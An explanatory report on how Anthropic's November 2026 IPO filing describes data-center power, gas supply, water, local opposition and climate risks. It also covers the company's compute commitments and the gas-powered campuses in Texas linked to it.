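# Data-center power, water and climate risks in Anthropic's IPO filing

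## The stock listing, the filing and Anthropic's need for power

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that develops the Claude AI models. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. Before a company can do this in the United States, it must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. In its S-1, Anthropic warned investors about scarce electricity, public opposition to data centers, water and land use, new regulation and climate change.

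Anthropic needs power because training AI models and running them for customers takes computing capacity, which the industry calls compute. Compute comes from racks of specialized chips that draw power day and night, so the industry measures a data center by its power draw rather than its floor space. The units are megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW), and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. Both measure the rate of energy use, so a site that draws one gigawatt for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour of energy. An average American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, a steady draw of about 1.2 kilowatts, so one gigawatt would supply more than 800,000 homes.

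The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. The 2028 figure would match the average power use of about 12 million homes, but it is a plan, and much of that capacity depends on buildings and power supplies that other companies have not yet finished.

### From confidential draft to listing

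Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. This route lets SEC staff review the document and send back comments before competitors and investors see it. The public version followed on October 26, the date on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the share price and the number of shares still blank. (Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, an article in Fortune, places the filing in September, which is wrong.)

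Anthropic amended its filing twice in November. On November 2 it added its third-quarter accounts, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. On November 10 it revised its total for future spending on compute, and by then it was proposing to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand was evidently higher than that, and on November 18, when the SEC declared the registration effective, Anthropic (2026) set final terms of 980 million shares at $83 each. Trading began on Nasdaq on November 19 under the symbol ANT.

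At that price the sale came to about $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Most press accounts use the $81 billion figure, which predates the final count. The underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, exercised their option to buy another 147 million shares, and when the offering closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds at $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought a further $26.0 billion of non-voting stock in a private sale alongside the offering. Several of them also supply Anthropic with chips or data center capacity.

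### What a risk factor is, and when it stops protecting the company

A risk factor is a passage in a securities filing that describes for investors what could harm the business. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky, explain how each one affects the company, and arrange them under headings. The rule discourages generic risks that any company might face and requires any that are included to go at the end of the section. Companies don't have to give probabilities, so a reader can't tell from a risk factor alone whether the company thinks the event is likely or remote.

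Companies tend to list many risks because doing so limits their liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy registered shares can sue the issuer over a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement without proving that the issuer meant to deceive anyone. A company that disclosed a risk beforehand can answer that it did not omit it. Specific warnings also protect a company's forecasts, because under the judge-made "bespeaks caution" doctrine, an optimistic projection does not mislead investors if such warnings accompany it. Congress wrote a similar protection into statute in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic's S-1 has only the judge-made protection. The resulting text is long and uneven in value. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who covers AI, called such filings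 mostly repetitious boilerplate but acknowledged that some parts matter.

The shelter has a limit: a warning that something "could" happen may itself mislead if it already has.

The leading example is *In re Alphabet*, decided by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit in 2021. In early 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Alphabet, Google's parent, had warned investors in its annual report that privacy failures could damage its reputation and business. In its next two quarterly reports, it said its risk factors had not materially changed. The court let the shareholders' suit go ahead, reasoning that a warning that presents a risk as purely hypothetical can mislead people when the risk has already materialized. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

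The same court went further in a 2023 case against Facebook. The company had warned that third parties might misuse its users' data, when it allegedly knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet hurt its business when it wrote the warning. The court held that the shareholders had still adequately alleged that the warning was misleading. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without ruling.

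These cases may not fully apply to Anthropic's filing. Both rulings decided only whether a suit could proceed, at a stage when judges assume the shareholders' allegations are true. Both also concerned periodic reports, under a different statute that requires proof of intent or recklessness. Courts in other parts of the country have been more forgiving of "may" and "could". But the Ninth Circuit covers California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, and Section 11 is harsher in one respect, because intent does not matter. Under Section 11, courts also judge a registration statement as of the day it takes effect. Anthropic's took effect on November 18, so anything that had gone wrong at a data center by then, not just by October 26, is relevant to whether "could" was accurate.

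### How Anthropic obtains compute

Anthropic owns little of the hardware it runs on and gets nearly all of its capacity by contract. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports from the filing that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense over the same six months was $8.9 billion, or 55% of revenue.

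The oldest kind of contract is for cloud service. A cloud provider owns the building and the chips, arranges the electricity, and sells the use of the machines. Anthropic has promised its main providers at least $110.0 billion (Amazon), $121.3 billion (Google) and $44.9 billion (Microsoft), according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the providers deliver. All three also invest in Anthropic and compete with it. Anthropic told investors that they might put their own computing needs first, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

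During 2026 Anthropic added a compute supplier, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also runs AI data centers. Those deals give Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, but on looser terms. One agreement, which costs $1.25 billion a month, lets either side cancel on ninety days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

A second route is to lease the facility itself. TeraWulf, a data center developer, has signed a twenty-year lease with Anthropic for roughly 401 MW at a Kentucky campus and is to hand over the capacity during 2027 and 2028. At other new US sites, the Australian financial group Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, will own and finance the buildings while Anthropic pays rent (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*).

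Anthropic's newest arrangement, which it calls Anthropic Direct, ties it most closely to particular sites. It leases the chips itself and places them in dedicated data centers, for which its partners find the land, secure the power and run the building. This lets Anthropic commit to data centers and chips separately, which a cloud contract does not. Data centers take longer to build than chips take to buy but account for a smaller part of the total cost, so Anthropic can, in its words, "secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are the AI chips). Because its models run on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, it can also decide late which of them to install.

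Anthropic also leases chips. One financing vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion. The first Anthropic Direct facility began operating in 2026, and Anthropic expects this route to supply a growing share of its compute. *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026) also stressed this move away from space in other companies' data centers.

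### Why a tenant still depends on power and permits

Power shortages and zoning fights are risks for both a data center's owner and its tenant. The owner raises the construction money, and a tenant who pays on delivery does not pay for a hall that never opens. But before anyone can switch on the chips, the developer needs land, permits and either a power plant on the site or a grid connection, meaning the lines, substations and approvals that let a large user draw from the public network. It also needs transformers and switchgear, and Anthropic warned that such electrical equipment can take years to procure. A delay at any step leaves the tenant without computing capacity it had planned to sell.

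Anthropic has little spare capacity to absorb that. It told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve, and that it had underestimated its needs before. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said costs significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year ones. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million, and gave that spending as a main cause, along with a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation program. The $5.0 billion is the full cost of the short-term compute, not just the premium on it, so it is not an exact measure of what a delay would cost. But a delay would affect shareholders in the same way, because the company would rent whatever compute was available, at a higher price,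 until the cheaper capacity opened.

Much of the cheaper capacity is uncertain. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identifies $213.8 billion of commitments that either depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or include termination rights. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that to fall due by the end of September 2027. SpaceX can begin giving notice on the first of its agreements in January 2027, well before most of the replacement capacity exists.

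Leases can also pass costs on to Anthropic. Some of the power and data center contracts run for 20 years and make Anthropic bear the cost of fuel, and the company has guaranteed up to $500 million of power purchases by one US data center provider. Renting has moved the construction off Anthropic's balance sheet, but the company still bears a fair amount of the energy risk.

### The size of the commitments

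As of June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. In its November 10 amendment, it put its total committed spending at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

In October Anthropic left the line for its overall commitment blank, and journalists reached differing totals by adding up the parts themselves. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* gave $530 billion of data center leasing deals. Forlini reached $542 billion to $567 billion by adding $417 billion of contracts to an estimate for future purchases of Google's chips. Forlini dated the $417 billion to the end of 2025, which cannot be right if leases and purchase commitments together came to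 about $105 billion on that date. Mowshowitz's total was roughly $800 billion.

| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum purchases, at June 30 | Global Data Center Hub |
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed but not begun, at June 30 | Global Data Center Hub |
| About $245 billion | Further minimums in contracts new or amended after June 30 | Global Data Center Hub |
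| $125–150 billion | Estimated Google chip capacity for 2028–2031, outside the commitments table | Global Data Center Hub |
| $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases together, November 2 amendment | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same total, November 10 amendment | EconoTimes |

The first three rows add up to $832 billion, which matches none of the published totals. Global Data Center Hub pointed out that the categories overlap and should not simply be added. For instance, the June figures may already include a contract that Anthropic amended in August. The November total is the safest to use because Anthropic netted out the overlaps itself.

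The commitments are also spread over many years. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Most of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so the first year's commitments slightly exceed annualized revenue. Growth has to cover the difference, and Anthropic tied its ability to pay to that growth. For the next year or two, though, it has cash. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, and the two share sales brought in about $118 billion more before fees. Anthropic can pay for a substation with that money, but it can't get one by next month.

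## What the filing says about power, water, opposition and climate

Anthropic described its power problem in the risk factors of its S-1, under the heading "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints". The risk factors start on page 26 and fill about 94 pages, according to *Anthropic’s risk factors include the end of humanity* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) puts their share of the document at about 30%. Electricity, water, public opposition and climate appear alongside rogue AI models, a feud with the Pentagon and the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

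*Anthropic Filing Reveals Concerns Over Data Center Pushback* (Raimonde, 2026), an Insurance Journal article, gives the fullest account of the filing's environmental wording. The file name of the article's picture includes "Bloomberg", so the article probably ran there first. If so, the same quotations in both outlets would count as one source.

### Electricity and fuel

Anthropic told investors that demand for electricity had grown faster than power plants and transmission networks, according to Ward (2026), in *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers*. New plants, lines and grid connections can take years to build, and meanwhile data center developers compete for the available electricity and suitable sites. Anthropic described access to power as a limit on data center expansion in several markets, including the United States, as Mercer (2026), in *Anthropic’s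 SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal*, reported. (Ward and Mercer both write for EconoTimes, a minor outlet, and they paraphrase the filing rather than quote it.)

Some of Anthropic's planned data centers will rely on gas-fired power plants built on site. A developer that builds its own plant can avoid waiting for a grid connection, but it needs a gas pipeline with spare capacity. Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026), written for the Appalachian gas industry, identified pipeline capacity as Anthropic's main worry, ahead of gas supply. Pipeline companies sell guaranteed, or "firm," space in advance, and utilities that heat homes use much of it on the coldest days. A power plant without firm space may have to shut down on those days, and a data center with no grid connection would have few other sources of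 power.

Anthropic also carries the price risk. Global Data Center Hub found no cap on its fuel pass-throughs, the terms that charge it for fuel. Some of these arrangements also include yearly price increases and take-or-pay terms, which require Anthropic to pay for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it.

For one gigawatt of gas-fired power running all year, each $1 increase in the price of gas per million British thermal units (Btu) would cost Anthropic roughly $70 million a year. A typical gas plant burns about 8 million Btu for each megawatt-hour it generates, so one gigawatt would burn about 70 trillion Btu over the year.

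Late power would cost much more than higher gas prices. Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter, and Parekh puts its 2026 capacity at 5 GW, so each gigawatt corresponds to roughly $1.1 billion of revenue a month. This estimate is crude because some of the capacity trains models instead of serving customers, and lost revenue isn't the same as lost profit. Still, if one gigawatt opened a month late, the lost revenue would be about as large as the extra fuel bill from paying a dollar more for gas for fifteen years.

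A delay is also hard to make up for. Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, while a power plant or grid connection can take longer. If a developer announces late in construction that the electricity won't arrive on time, Anthropic has missed the normal window for ordering a replacement. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said Anthropic could then ration existing customers, keep new ones waiting, or rent scarce compute, possibly at a higher price. The analyst thought Anthropic had some cushion, but not an unlimited one.

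Anthropic told investors that failing to secure enough power, or a legal or regulatory change that restricted the supply, could "adversely affect our cost structure" and "limit our ability to scale our compute infrastructure". It added that its ability to develop models and serve customers could also suffer.

Anthropic could also lose money if the power arrives on schedule but customer demand falls short. Axios' *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) noted that customers can cut their usage relatively quickly, while Anthropic's minimum payments stay the same. Missing certain obligations could put it in default on others, bring forward debt repayments and endanger its access to computing infrastructure. Long power contracts add to this risk. The chips Anthropic leases with Broadcom's backing are on five-year terms, so it could replace the chips in a building three times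 and still owe money under a 20-year power contract.

### Utility bills and permission to build

Anthropic acknowledged that it may face regulatory hurdles in securing power if people think its activities affect utility costs or the environment, Raimonde reported. It could face these hurdles even where it has not raised anyone's bill, because they depend on what people believe.

*Covering electricity price increases*, Anthropic's announcement of its pledge to pay for such increases, describes two ways a data center can raise electricity bills. Connecting a large site to the grid often requires new transmission lines or substations, and other customers may share the cost. New demand also tightens the electricity market, which raises the price for everyone who buys from it.

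From there the harm to Anthropic takes several steps. Residents see higher bills and blame the data center. They complain to the state utility commission, which sets electricity rates, or to elected legislators and county officials. Those officials then slow the connection, attach conditions or charge large users more. The developer finishes the building but can't get power for it, and Anthropic is left without compute it had expected to sell. The sequence can stop at any step, and a commission might well settle the matter with a special rate for large users, in which case Anthropic would pay more but still get its electricity on time.

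Perception matters because a household gets a single electricity bill, which may rise for several reasons at once, such as storm repairs, higher gas prices and new substations. Residents can't see how much of the increase a particular company caused. Anthropic's pledge covers the increases that its own data centers cause, but it may not persuade people who disagree about why their bills rose.

A data center with its own gas plant needs less from the grid, so it should add less to other people's bills for lines and substations. But the plant pollutes the air near the site and requires an air permit, so a developer that chooses gas to avoid a dispute over electricity prices may face an environmental dispute instead.

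### Land, water and the brand

On local opposition, Anthropic wrote that data centers had caused "public controversy and regulatory scrutiny regarding environmental impact, land and water use". The sentence describes the industry in general and doesn't name a project or give figures for land or water use.

Land affects the company's costs mainly through permits. A developer may need a county to rezone farmland, and opponents can oppose the rezoning at the hearing or challenge the approval in court. The developer then waits, redesigns the project or looks for another site, and must restart parts of the power application if it moves. Raimonde cited the recent example of Oracle, which invoked a force majeure clause over a delayed New Mexico campus intended to serve OpenAI. Such a clause excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from performing a contract.

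Water and electricity use are more closely linked than the sentence suggests. Evaporative cooling consumes water but uses less electricity than mechanical chilling. If a town refuses to supply the water, the operator can often switch to chillers, but it will then need more power for the same amount of computing, which can worsen an electricity shortage.

Anthropic also told investors that its brand attracts heightened scrutiny over "perceived societal, environmental, labor, health, and safety-related impacts". Renting most of its capacity gives it little protection from this scrutiny, because critics can link it to sites that other companies built and run. Critics have already done so in Memphis, where Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX at data centers with disputed gas turbines. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was engaging with residents and city officials, according to Fortune's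 *AI giants are quiet on climate* (August 2026).

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives critics a standard to measure it against. On the cover of its S-1, it acknowledged a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with those of people "materially affected by our conduct", which would seem to include a family living beside a gas turbine. Delaware law lets shareholders, but not neighbors, sue to enforce this duty, so the pressure from neighbors is on Anthropic's reputation.

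Of these risks, brand damage is the hardest to connect to lost money. A customer might leave, or an engineer might decline a job, but most businesses presumably choose an AI model for its quality and price. Investors don't seem to have minded much either. Fortune observed that neither criticism of the Memphis site nor SpaceX's thin environmental disclosures appeared to hurt SpaceX's stock offering, and Anthropic later sold its shares above the range it had first proposed. But we can't tell from investors' reactions how a county commissioner will vote on a data center with Anthropic as its tenant.

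### Changing standards and extreme weather

Anthropic warned that environmental standards could become stricter or looser. It attributed the possible changes to "changing governmental priorities and shifting public and political views regarding climate change", and to disagreement over how governments should treat different sources of power. Heatmap News' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Is Worried About Data Center Power, ESG Backlash* (2026) highlighted the political side in its title. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, criteria that some investors use to judge companies and that many American politicians now attack.

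Marcellus Drilling News reported in October 2026 that the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed rolling back methane regulations. Looser rules would help a company that needs gas quickly, but a power contract with an initial 20-year term will outlast the current administration and several later ones. A later government could require new pollution controls, restrict a plant's operating hours or tax its emissions, and Anthropic would still owe its payments. Ward reported that Anthropic pays for fuel and related charges, so a tax on gas could raise its costs fairly directly.

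Anthropic needs more power from almost any source, so a government hostile to wind or solar power could also hurt the company by delaying projects that would have added electricity to a crowded grid.

The last of these warnings concerns the physical effects of climate change, including extreme weather. Heatmap News highlighted California wildfires, which presumably threaten the company's San Francisco offices and staff more than its data centers in Kentucky or Tennessee. Heat is a more obvious problem for data centers. Cooling equipment uses more power on hot afternoons, when households are also running air conditioners and the grid has the least spare capacity. An operator may have to cut back its computing or start backup generators, and repeated outages would reduce the capacity Anthropic can sell.

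All of this concerns the climate's effects on Anthropic. Worland criticized the company for relying on gas while saying little about the consequences for the climate. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, complained more broadly that the risk factors covered how AI could harm Anthropic's shareholders but omitted how its products could harm everyone else. He proposed that the company publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harm to outsiders.

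The SEC's rules explain much of the omission, since risk factors are meant to inform people buying shares. But Chakravorti also argued that harm to outsiders can eventually hurt investors, as with electricity bills. Anthropic warned that higher bills for its neighbors could lead regulators to object, which would create problems for the company. It seems not to have applied the same reasoning to emissions in any detail.

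### Established facts and possible harm

Anthropic stated a good deal of this as fact. The table separates those statements from the events it said could happen.

| Subject | Stated as fact | Stated as a possibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Demand has grown faster than supply, and Anthropic has lacked enough compute | Anthropic fails to secure power and can't expand or serve customers |
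| Fuel | Anthropic bears the fuel cost at some planned sites | Gas prices rise or pipelines run short of capacity |
| Bills and environment | Data centers have caused controversy and regulatory scrutiny | A perceived effect on costs or the environment leads to regulatory hurdles |
| Standards | Environmental rules continue to change | New rules restrict electricity or raise compliance costs |
| Climate | None quoted | Extreme weather disrupts the business |

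Most of what the filing states as fact concerns the whole industry or contracts that Anthropic has signed, while most of what it presents as possible is harm to Anthropic. In the passages on power and opposition that Raimonde quoted, the company did not name any site of its own that had already been delayed. If there had been such a delay and Anthropic had not disclosed it, saying only that delays "could" happen would have been legally risky.

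The last step in the sequence, in which too little capacity leads to higher spending, had already happened by the third quarter. Anthropic's accounts don't establish that a lack of electricity caused the shortage. Demand above Anthropic's forecasts would have produced the same shortage even if every power plant had opened on time.

Similarly, the filing has figures for Anthropic's contracts but very few for the potential damage. Anthropic disclosed the size of its power-purchase guarantee and the length of its longest terms. The warnings quoted by Raimonde include no probability, expected length of delay or monthly cost. An uncapped fuel charge has no maximum to disclose, but Anthropic could have shown how much its costs would change if gas became, say, 50% more expensive. Companies routinely publish such estimates for interest rates and currencies.

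### The November amendments

The November amendments seem to have left the main points of the power warning unchanged. Marcellus Drilling News reported the on-site gas plants and the pipeline concern from the October filing, and Global Data Center Hub reported the gas plants and the fuel pass-throughs. Ward reported all three from the November 2 amendment. Rijo's account of what was new in that version highlighted the updated finances and added text on AI safety. Ward and Mercer paraphrased, so smaller changes to the wording are possible.

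The dollar amounts accompanying the warning did change between November 2 and November 10. According to Mercer, the November 2 figures were $69.8 billion in commitments due within twelve months of September 30 and $447.5 billion that Anthropic expected to incur before the end of 2030. Both were about 1% higher on November 10. Total commitments rose by $5.5 billion, a small change for Anthropic but more than its entire compute and infrastructure expense in some recent quarters.

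In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed in late September to take over orders for 1.7 GW of gas generators, at a cost of about $3.4 billion. Neither Anthropic nor the seller has publicly confirmed the deal. Mercer noted that the November 2 amendment did not name the seller or specify whether the total commitments included the generators. If the report is right, Anthropic committed billions of dollars to getting around the power shortage a month before it described that shortage to the public in general terms.

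### The prediction in August

CNBC reported on August 21 that Anthropic's prospectus would list public resistance to AI as a "key risk factor", according to 凤凰网's *曝Anthropic招股书把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素* (2026), a Chinese account of the story. CNBC cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Anthropic was then holding "testing the waters" meetings, where a company can gauge large investors' interest before its public filing.

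Investors at those meetings repeatedly asked the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, about competition, pressure on margins from open models and the possible effect of slower data center construction, according to 杨, in *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*, on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The article says an AI company's revenue depends directly on its computing capacity, so slower construction could weaken Anthropic's growth.

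Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* raised the question of how far the disclosure would go, and suggested that a thorough one might have to mention disruptive protests, including reported gunfire and a Molotov cocktail. It contrasted this with SpaceX's prospectus, which mentioned a reliance on natural gas under regulation and apparently had nothing on philosophical opposition to AI.

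CNBC's sources were right that the filing would mention opposition to data centers. Whether it is a "key" risk is harder to assess, because companies don't score their risks. In the passages that reporters quoted, opposition matters to Anthropic largely because it can obstruct power and construction. Those passages use restrained language such as "public controversy", which could cover anything from a petition to a firebombing.

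When the filing became public, general news outlets mostly led with other dangers. Axios and Nolan emphasized Anthropic's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Energy and technology publications paid more attention to natural gas. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic says it will be burning lots of natural gas*, presented fossil fuels as a threat to the company's spending, while Marcellus Drilling News told drillers, pipeline companies and landowners who collect gas royalties to take notice. These groups could gain sales from a pipeline shortage that is a risk for Anthropic.

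### Standard caution or a specific constraint

A skeptic could fairly call much of this text the boilerplate that Mowshowitz complained of. Other companies have begun to use similar language. Intelligize's *Data Centers Generate AI—and Risk—for Issuers* quotes Stratcap Digital Infrastructure, which told investors that "community opposition, litigation or permitting delays" could slow or stop its projects. DPC Holdings, which makes power equipment, warned in June that "grid availability, environmental permitting or other constraints" could reduce demand for its turbines.

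But companies may use similar language because they face the same problem. Stratcap develops the sort of project Anthropic needs, and DPC sells equipment for powering it. If both expect delays, Anthropic's warning looks more credible, at least as a description of the industry. The similar language mainly weakens the case that Anthropic's problem is unusual.

The sentence about land and water could appear unchanged in another large AI company's filing, as could most of the language about the brand, changing standards and extreme weather. These warnings are reasonable, but an investor could learn most of what they contain from a newspaper.

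The passage on power and fuel reads less like boilerplate. Anthropic registered with the SEC under industry code 7372, for prepackaged software, and few companies in that category face risks from gas pipelines. It disclosed dedicated gas plants, uncapped fuel costs and 20-year terms, which are specific obligations that make sense only if Anthropic or its partners expect electricity to be hard to get. Global Data Center Hub went further and called power the binding constraint, the one that limits everything else. It also argued that developers can finance new power plants only because of Anthropic's long-term payment commitments.

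That conclusion may be too strong. Chips, transformers and construction crews can also be scarce, and a long contract shows that Anthropic needs power, but not that power is the scarcest thing it needs. Lawyers would probably have disclosed terms this large even if management weren't worried. The better evidence that management takes the risk seriously is what Anthropic has paid or promised to reduce it: the $500 million guarantee, the pledge on consumers' bills and, if the Financial Times was right, the generators.

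Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* also relays stories of data center developers who damaged gas turbines and called power companies for help because they lacked the expertise to run and maintain them. These anecdotes include no names or numbers and don't concern Anthropic's sites in particular. They suggest that mechanical failure is a risk in addition to the fuel-price and pipeline problems that Latitude Media took from Anthropic's filing.

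The power warning is weak for investors because it gives no timetable. Before the S-1 became public, Morningstar's analyst wanted to know how much of Anthropic's capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under contract, how much was under construction, when it would receive power and what delays would cost. Anthropic disclosed hundreds of billions of dollars of leases that begin between 2026 and 2028. That total partly answers the question about contracts, but it doesn't show which buildings will have electricity when the chips arrive.

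## Gas plants in Texas and the purchase of gas generators

Reporters have linked Anthropic to at least three large campuses in central Texas, two with their own gas plants. A Texas company also reportedly sold Anthropic its orders for gas generators. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), a case study of Anthropic's electricity supply, estimated that on-site gas would provide about 2.5 GW, or a quarter of the power Anthropic has contracted.

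### Why developers build their own plants

A developer who wants a gigawatt from the public network first asks the local utility, which studies whether its lines can carry the load and lists the upgrades needed. Ordering the transformers, buying rights-of-way and stringing the lines can then take longer than building the data center. At Hubbard, a small town northeast of Waco, the developer Nexus Data Centers scheduled about 22 months for its first building, from January 2026 to October 2027, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026). A new high-voltage line often takes four years or more.

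With on-site generation, the developer puts a power plant beside the data center and connects the two directly. The industry calls this "behind the meter" because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. It gives developers more choice of land, because gas pipelines cross much of rural Texas, while few places have a spare gigawatt of grid capacity and many developers want them.

Many data center developers now plan to generate their own power from gas. Better Data Center Project counted 177 GW of this planned capacity, though developers will surely cancel some of it.

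Because of that popularity, developers who give up on the utility may have to wait for a turbine instead. Anthropic's warning about slow deliveries of electrical equipment also covers turbines and generators, whose manufacturers face higher prices, tariffs and limited production capacity, Hong reported.

A private plant also has to do several jobs that the grid normally does, such as covering for failed generators. When a power station on the public grid fails, hundreds of others make up the difference, but a campus with no grid connection needs its own spare machines. For a campus that runs on four big turbines, one spare adds a quarter to the equipment bill, whereas a campus with several hundred small engines might add only a tenth.

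A campus's power draw can also change faster than most gas generators can follow. During training, thousands of chips start and pause together, so demand can jump or drop within seconds. Batteries can supply or absorb the difference. *Nexus*, an entry in Baxtel's data-center directory, lists turbines, engines and battery storage for the Hubbard campus.

On-site generation mostly removes the risk of waiting for someone else to build a transmission line. But the developer must then secure fuel and an air permit, maintain the plant, and deal with neighbors who live near its exhaust. Some developers rely on gas for only a few years, until they are connected to the grid, and then keep the plant as backup. Anthropic's 20-year terms suggest that at least some of its plants are meant to be permanent.

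### The Texas campuses

Axios' *Anthropic considers Texas data center expansion* brought together reports from three other outlets, each about a different site.

The largest gas plant would be a dedicated 1.6 GW plant at a campus near Waco. Anthropic has signed leases at the campus, according to the Wall Street Journal.

This may well be the Hubbard project. *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic would be the main tenant of Nexus's 2,900-acre campus, which will also run on its own gas plant. The location fits, but the size is less clear because Oladimeji (2026) described Nexus's plan, as first reported in December, as a 600 MW project. Nexus is building in phases, so 600 MW could be the first phase. The two could also be separate campuses, in which case Anthropic has a fourth site in the state.

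Hubbard is the best documented of the Texas sites. Nexus has arranged about $16 billion of project finance. Google guaranteed the senior debt, which is repaid first if the borrower defaults. The investment firm Eagle Point led a further loan of about $1.3 billion, which is riskier because it is repaid after the senior debt. The loan completed the financing for the first phase and let Nexus make its final investment decision, its commitment to build.

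Baxtel lists the state air permit needed to run the power plant as pending, although construction of the first building has already begun. Texas regulators seldom refuse such permits, so a delay is more likely than a refusal. But if the permit came late, Nexus could have a finished building without electricity, much as Anthropic warned investors.

Anthropic signed a $9.1 billion lease, according to Bloomberg, for a campus in Rockdale, northeast of Austin, on the site of a former Alcoa aluminum smelter. The landlord is Riot Platforms, a bitcoin mining company that already had about 700 MW of grid capacity there. Smelters and bitcoin mines both use a lot of electricity, so the site already has much of the heavy equipment that a new campus would wait years for. Axios mentioned no gas plant at Rockdale. The supply of old smelters is limited, and bitcoin miners with large grid connections have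 become sought-after landlords because their sites also have this equipment.

The Austin Business Journal reported that Anthropic was in talks to occupy a planned 2,842-acre campus with a 710 MW gas plant near Cedar Creek in Bastrop County, southeast of Austin. Anthropic has not finalized a deal. County officials told Axios they were reviewing development applications.

| Site | Power supply | Anthropic's position | Still unsettled |
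| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near Waco | 1.6 GW on-site gas plant | Leases signed, per the Wall Street Journal | Whether this is the Hubbard campus |
| Hubbard | On-site gas; 600 MW in an early report | Main tenant, per an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg | Air permit |
| Rockdale | Existing grid connection | $9.1 billion lease signed, per Bloomberg | How much capacity will be ready, and when |
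| Cedar Creek, Bastrop County | 710 MW on-site gas plant | In talks | Lease, air permit and county review |

If Hubbard is the Waco site, the gas plants in these reports would total about 2.3 GW if they all go ahead. That is close to Better Data Center Project's total for on-site gas across all of Anthropic's sites, though the two figures may not cover the same projects.

Some Bastrop County residents want to stop the Cedar Creek project. A group called Lost Pines Watch objects that homes, schools and childcare facilities surround the site, which it calls "not an appropriate location for industrial-scale development". The group is pressing the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's pollution regulator, to closely examine the plant's air permit. In Hill County, which includes Hubbard, residents objected to a tax break that Nexus had requested, and the company withdrew the request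 in April.

The Texas Tribune's *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas* (2025) described a woman near New Braunfels who feared losing the quiet of her wooded property after developers proposed a 1,200 MW private gas plant on the ranch across the street.

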